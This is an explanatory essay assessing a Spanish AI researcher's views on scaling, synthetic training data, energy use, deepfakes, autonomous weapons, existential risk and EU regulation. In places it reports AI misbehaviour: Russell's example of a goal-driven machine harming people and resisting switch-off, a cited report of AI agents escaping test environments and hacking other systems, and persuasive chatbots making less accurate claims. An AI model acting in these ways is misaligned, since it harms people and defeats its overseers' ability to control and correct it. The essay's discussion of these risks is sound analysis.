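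These findings are hard to reconcile with the preface to Torres's textbook, where he writes that the main constraint on AI is no longer new algorithmic ideas but the ability to run training efficiently at scale. Good engineering in his field does get more operations per second out of the same chips. That gain is missing from Kaplan's figures, which measure only the number of operations, but it can't explain why a model needs fewer of them.

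There is a better defence of his emphasis on computing. Researchers have to try out new methods, and trials need machines. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling the machines alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%. Doubling the labour alone increases it by 46%, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point is plausible, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Torres's claim that machines set the pace therefore holds up better for a laboratory as a whole than for any single model.

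### Training on machine-made text

In the 2023 interview with El Periódico, Torres warned about training models on text written by other models, which is one response to the data shortage. A model can learn a falsehood from such text as if it were true. Training the next model on that text distorts the original sample and makes false answers more likely. Developers get more data this way, he said, but no new knowledge. He acknowledged that the internet already contained plenty of false information before ChatGPT.

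In an invented example, 10% of the human texts on some subject are false. Each model repeats the falsehoods in its training text and garbles 5% of the true statements. So if a share *f* of the training text is false, the share of false answers is *f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*).

| Training text for models 2 and 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 14.5% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
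| Half human text, half the previous model's | 14.5% | 16.6% | 17.7% |
| The previous model's text, after a check that removes 80% of the falsehoods | 14.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% |

Errors keep accumulating when all the text is machine-made. They level off at about 18.6% when half the text is human, and they fall when the check is good enough.

Research has found the same broad pattern. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of a small language model, each on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later the text turned to nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. "Model collapse", as they called it, shows up mainly as a loss of variety. That is not quite what Torres described,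 but both problems come from models learning each other's mistakes. The damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away old data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing that text, the models did not collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that checking machine-made examples and discarding the bad ones can also prevent collapse.

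Torres's warning was therefore correct for unchecked text, but he was wrong to say that machine-made data adds no new knowledge. Chapter 4 of his own book covers programs that get good at games by playing against themselves. The rules determine who won, so the program can learn something no human taught it. Developers can do much the same with code and mathematics, where a program can test the answer, but it is much harder with history or politics.

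### Ten million hours of Netflix

When Rada asked about AI's environmental impact, Torres said that the supercomputers used for training consume a lot of electricity but that this is "not the problem". He said that if Netflix's nearly ten million Spanish subscribers watched a film for an hour, they would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 once. He blamed the digital world as a whole and thought people should consume less in general.

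The comparison is about right. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency estimated in *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) that an hour of streaming uses 0.077 kilowatt-hours, including the viewer's screen. The Carbon Trust's *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021) gives a higher figure of about 0.188 kilowatt-hours.

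- With Kamiya's figure, ten million hours use 770 megawatt-hours, so training GPT-3 equals about 1 hour 40 minutes of viewing by everyone.
- With the Carbon Trust's figure, they use 1,880 megawatt-hours, so it equals about 41 minutes.

But GPT-3 was already almost four years old when he said this. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 317 times as many operations as training GPT-3 did. Even if newer chips do five times as much work per unit of electricity, which is only a rough assumption, that training takes more than 60 times the energy. Torres also counted only training, not everyday use. In the textbook he writes that the cost of answering millions of queries can exceed all of a model's other lifetime costs.

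Torres's emphasis on energy has changed. In *Looking Forward*, chapter 17 of the textbook, he calls energy "the new bottleneck". He cites projections that electricity demand from American data centres could double by 2028, and notes that the buildings also need water, steel, concrete and land. He expects many new centres to rely on natural gas in the near term, and says that most experts don't expect large-scale use of nuclear-powered data centres before the mid-2030s.

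This isn't a complete reversal. In 2024 he was answering a question about the climate, whereas the textbook is mainly about what engineers can build and pay for. He also had a point about the rest of the digital world, since an expert comment published by Science Media Centre España cites a report that puts AI's share of data-centre electricity at about 20% in 2025. But the same report projects 40% by 2030, and with a share that large it would be hard to say that AI is not the problem.

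### Scale with a purpose

In chapter 17 Torres also warns that the race to build ever-larger data centres risks creating an "illusion of infinite scalability", the belief that AI will keep getting more intelligent if companies simply add hardware. He expects diminishing returns, rising costs and physical limits to get in the way. There is a financial problem too, because the buildings and power connections should last for decades, while the chips are out of date within a few years.

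To show how far the race has gone, Torres cites xAI's Colossus centre in Memphis, designed for up to 200,000 GPUs, about 45 times as many as MareNostrum 5 has. The chip shortage of 2023 evidently did not stop the richest companies. Torres now calls MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, modest by comparison but still essential for open research and teaching. He likewise presents the BSC's new quantum computer as a small experimental device, not a rival to GPUs for training AI.

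Torres thinks scale must serve a purpose. In his view, engineers should ask how much useful work a system delivers for its energy, materials and cost, and a small model on a phone or a hospital's own server will sometimes be the better choice. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't show how far scaling can go. A company that expects a larger model to do valuable research also has a purpose, and the gains since 2024 give it some reason for confidence.

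Torres looks to learning from experience for further progress. He follows an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, who argue that AI will gain less from imitating people than from acting and observing the results. The popular book places learning from experience before brute force in the history of AI, and the textbook presents its return as the next stage, in which a robot or program produces new training data through its own actions.

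Part of this has already happened, since reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in reasoning models. But Torres describes systems that keep learning while people use them, which seem much further off. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to see whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The first results suggested that they struggle to improve.

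## Which dangers does he put first, and does he think AI threatens humanity?

Torres worries most about the harm that people can already do with AI. In 2023 and 2024 he was far more concerned about false information, surveillance and weapons than about machines turning on their makers. In his recorded statements from those years, he neither claims that AI threatens humanity's survival nor rules it out. In September 2023 El Periódico asked him whether the technology companies' warnings of such a threat were a smokescreen. He replied that AI's present state already worried him, because it could do great damage through disinformation and military use.

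### Fake news and wealth in few hands

His gravest prediction about society combines two of these worries. In March 2024 he told Rada that a few people controlled the AI business and were getting richer, and that this, together with the ease of making fake news, could lead to a great social crisis. He didn't explain how. One plausible explanation, for which he offered no evidence, is that people who lose income while a few owners get rich have a real grievance, and fake news makes it easy to turn their anger on the wrong target.

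As an example of how the companies gain their power, he said OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone to run a massive experiment and refine its models, not out of altruism, and that users gave up their data in exchange. He had made a related point in November 2023 in *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA* (Sales, 2023), a feature in which the magazine Telos questioned six Spanish AI specialists. He wrote that search engines and phones capture people's preferences very well and can come to infer how they think, which extends the power of the companies or governments that control the data.

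In the same answers he warned that algorithms inherit bias from their training data and can make discriminatory or mistaken decisions. He asked whether the algorithm's creator or its user should be responsible for the damage. European law still only partly settles that question. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as reported in an opinion piece on the website AIhub. A revised directive on defective products applies from 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for faulty software, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

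### His mother and the cloned voice

Half of humanity was due to vote in 2024, and Rada asked what citizens should do about fakes they couldn't distinguish from reality. Torres advised them to be critical and to get their information from serious outlets. He said he was very careful with what reached him on WhatsApp, and he thought that anyone influenced only by the bubble Facebook or TikTok had built for them was in trouble. He added that his conversation with Rada was long enough to make a bot with his voice, and that his mother couldn't tell it from him.

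People can barely tell a stranger's real voice from an AI copy. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played people short recordings of real speakers and of AI copies. Listeners judged 58% of the copies and 62% of the real voices to be human.

If 1 call in 100 is fake and a listener does exactly as well as the people in that experiment, then out of 10,000 calls, the listener suspects 42 of the 100 fake ones and 3,762 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 1.1% of the suspected calls are fake, compared with 1% of all calls, so listening carefully hardly helps to identify fakes.

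Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested something closer to Torres's example in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. When one was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. But the listeners didn't know the speakers, and people recognise familiar voices much better than unfamiliar ones. Torres's mother might notice something odd about a clone of his voice, though probably less easily on a bad line or if the voice said he had been in an accident.

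The most useful part of his advice is to rely on trustworthy channels, because calling the person back on a known number works however good the imitation is. Being "critical" helps little if it only means listening more closely.

### Deepfakes and elections

In the 2024 elections, deepfakes did less damage than many people had feared. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call from a copy of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. But in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intention to deceive in half of the cases, which came from around the world. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that such material had measurably changed an election result, though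 they had little data on how it affected voters.

A later case in Ireland fits the pattern. Days before the October 2025 presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote.

This is good evidence against sudden electoral disaster, but not against a slow loss of trust. Studies of public clips also miss much of what circulates in private WhatsApp groups. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of Spanish AI who answered the same questions in Telos, feared that a court would one day be unable to use a video of a crime because nobody could tell whether it was genuine.

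Warnings don't fully solve the problem either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a fake confession. Many let it affect their judgement of guilt even after a warning that it was fake.

Torres talked mostly about faked voices and pictures, but ordinary conversation with a chatbot may be a bigger danger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

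### Cameras and weapons

Torres told Rada that Europe was right to limit face recognition strictly because governments can use it for social control. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped person. The Act's preamble excludes prisons from publicly accessible places, so the ban would not settle the Catalan debate about prison cameras.

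He is firmest about weapons. In September 2023 he said that military use of AI should be banned. In March 2024 he described himself as very anti-militarist and said, more narrowly, that nobody should be allowed to make autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

He gave no detailed argument, but the usual one for a ban is that if no person chose the target, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. Opponents reply that such weapons could be more accurate than frightened soldiers, and that only law-abiding countries would give them up. The second objection applies to every arms treaty, and some have still been worth having.

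The AI Act can't impose this ban, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes. International rules depend largely on the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's president said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate.

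Russia refused to accept the verb "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the instrument has no settled legal status. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant.

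### Why he ranks the distant danger lower

Rada asked Torres whether AI might one day regulate itself. He replied that the question took it for granted that AI was aware of itself. His argument, with its unstated first step filled in, seems to be this:

1. An AI that decided humanity's future for itself would have to be conscious.
2. A conscious machine is impossible with current technology, and nothing suggests that one could exist soon.
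3. People can already do terrible things with current technology.
4. Society should therefore deal with the nearer harms first.

He said that other problems were more imminent, but that he wasn't telling people to ignore the distant risk. He saw no problem as long as AI remained under human control, and said that nobody should give it "absolute autonomy". In his Telos answers, he acknowledged that the pace of progress might surprise people again.

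These qualifications make his position more reasonable, but AI's safety then depends on whether people can keep control of it, and he doesn't say how they would.

### A wrong goal, pursued well

Stuart Russell, whom Torres cites on how far AI is from human abilities, rejects the first step. In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". In a thought experiment in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), you examine a program and predict that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the program is also conscious doesn't change your prediction.

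In Russell's account, the danger comes from a badly specified goal. He imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives people tumours so that it can run more trials. The machine isn't malicious, but its instructions leave out most of what people care about. It would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it can't cure cancer once it is off. Torres's condition that AI stays under human control therefore assumes that people have solved the problem Russell is worried about.

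One of Torres's examples supports Russell. He told Rada that social networks, which use AI, have taken on a life of their own and are crushing young people. Suppose a calm, accurate video holds a viewer for four minutes and an alarming false one for six. A program that maximises viewing time will show the false one, although nobody asked it to spread falsehoods. At the launch of his book, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Torres said that AI can be beneficial or harmful depending on who uses it and for what purpose, but the video program does harm without any user intending it.

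Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and hacked other systems during tests that year. Explaining this does not require assuming that the agents were conscious.

Torres could drop consciousness from the argument and keep much of his conclusion, because a system with a wrong goal would also have to carry out long plans, get hold of money, machines or weapons, and defeat the people trying to stop it before it could cause a catastrophe. Two of his colleagues at the BSC were still reassuring in September 2026. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research there, told del Castillo (2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*) that the real risk was misuse by people with bad intentions. Diego Perino, who directs its AI institute, said that we are not close to an AI catastrophe, according to Europa Press's *Diego Perino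 (Barcelona Supercomputing Center)* (2026). Meanwhile, criminals already use cloned voices to defraud people.

This is a good reason to work on present harms, but not to postpone work on the others. If very capable agents arrive in five years and learning to control them takes ten, people who wait for clear danger will start too late. The right order of priorities depends on how quickly agents improve and how long safety research takes, and we can't work out either from a claim about consciousness.

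### Do Musk's and Altman's motives matter?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it while investing in an AI company of his own, and Torres told El Periódico that people like him didn't inspire much confidence. A few months later he asked Rada what Musk was playing at, and why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had gone into AI if it worried him so much.

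Rada then raised the technology writer Marta Peirano's suspicion that industry leaders ask for regulation to protect their monopoly. Torres called this speculation that could apply to any industry, but he agreed that limits on obtaining what the leading companies already have would keep those companies dominant.

A person's motives matter much less when the argument is public and anyone can examine it than when others have to take that person's word. Russell signed the same letter, so distrust of Musk isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December, so he didn't invent the warning to protect ChatGPT, although this doesn't answer Torres's question about him.

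Companies that want light regulation also have a reason to play the danger down, as does anyone whose work depends on building larger machines. Torres's suspicion is a good reason to look closely at any rules the big companies propose, but not to think their warnings are false.

### Rules without a slowdown

Torres told Rada that he didn't think AI development should slow down, but he wanted firm bans on some uses and an end to the "nonsense" of trying things first and seeing later what happens. In his March 2024 column, he cited the European Medicines Agency as a model and asked for regulation as soon as possible, covering AI's effects on work as well as the technology.

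These wishes conflict more than he acknowledged. A company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown in trials that the product is safe and works. The agency then has up to 210 days, or about seven months, to assess the evidence, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. That is longer than the pause requested in the 2023 letter. The letter's pause would have stopped training, while a drug-style regulator would delay only the release. But a regulator that could never delay a product would be very unlike the medicines agency.

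The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring, and mostly requires transparency elsewhere. In 2023 Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now told El Periódico that the law would be useless if developers could decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The final version lets them do so in some cases if they document their reasons.

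In late 2026 the EU AI Act is only partly in operation. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). According to Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. But AIhub says that the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the Act, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. That delay mainly concerns high-risk systems. General-purpose models still don't need an agency's approval before release, so companies can continue to "try it and see".

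Torres also wanted the law to guarantee actors a royalty whenever somebody uses their voice. This would help with dubbed films and advertisements, where a company can be billed, but it wouldn't protect his mother from a fraudster.

### European chips and supercomputers

Torres thinks regulation alone isn't enough, because Europe would still depend on other people's AI. He told Rada that ChatGPT's models have their own morals and biases because their makers train them on data of their own. He repeated a line from Mateo Valero, the BSC's director, that Europe is refereeing a match it isn't playing in. He wanted more large supercomputers, built with European chips, so that Europe could control its own AI.

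Some of this is under way. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) announced that DARE, a project to develop European processors, had launched. In January 2026, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) reported in *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer* a €129 million AI upgrade for MareNostrum 5. The European Commission has since proposed a second Chips Act and a law on cloud computing and AI (*La Unio Europea reforca la seva autonomia digital*).

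Europe is still far from independent. A subsidiary of Japan's Fujitsu leads the consortium upgrading MareNostrum 5, together with Telefónica. JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's most powerful supercomputer in 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. European models could reduce the power of a few American companies and better reflect European languages and laws. They would do little to stop disinformation, because anyone who wanted to fake a voice could still use a model from elsewhere.
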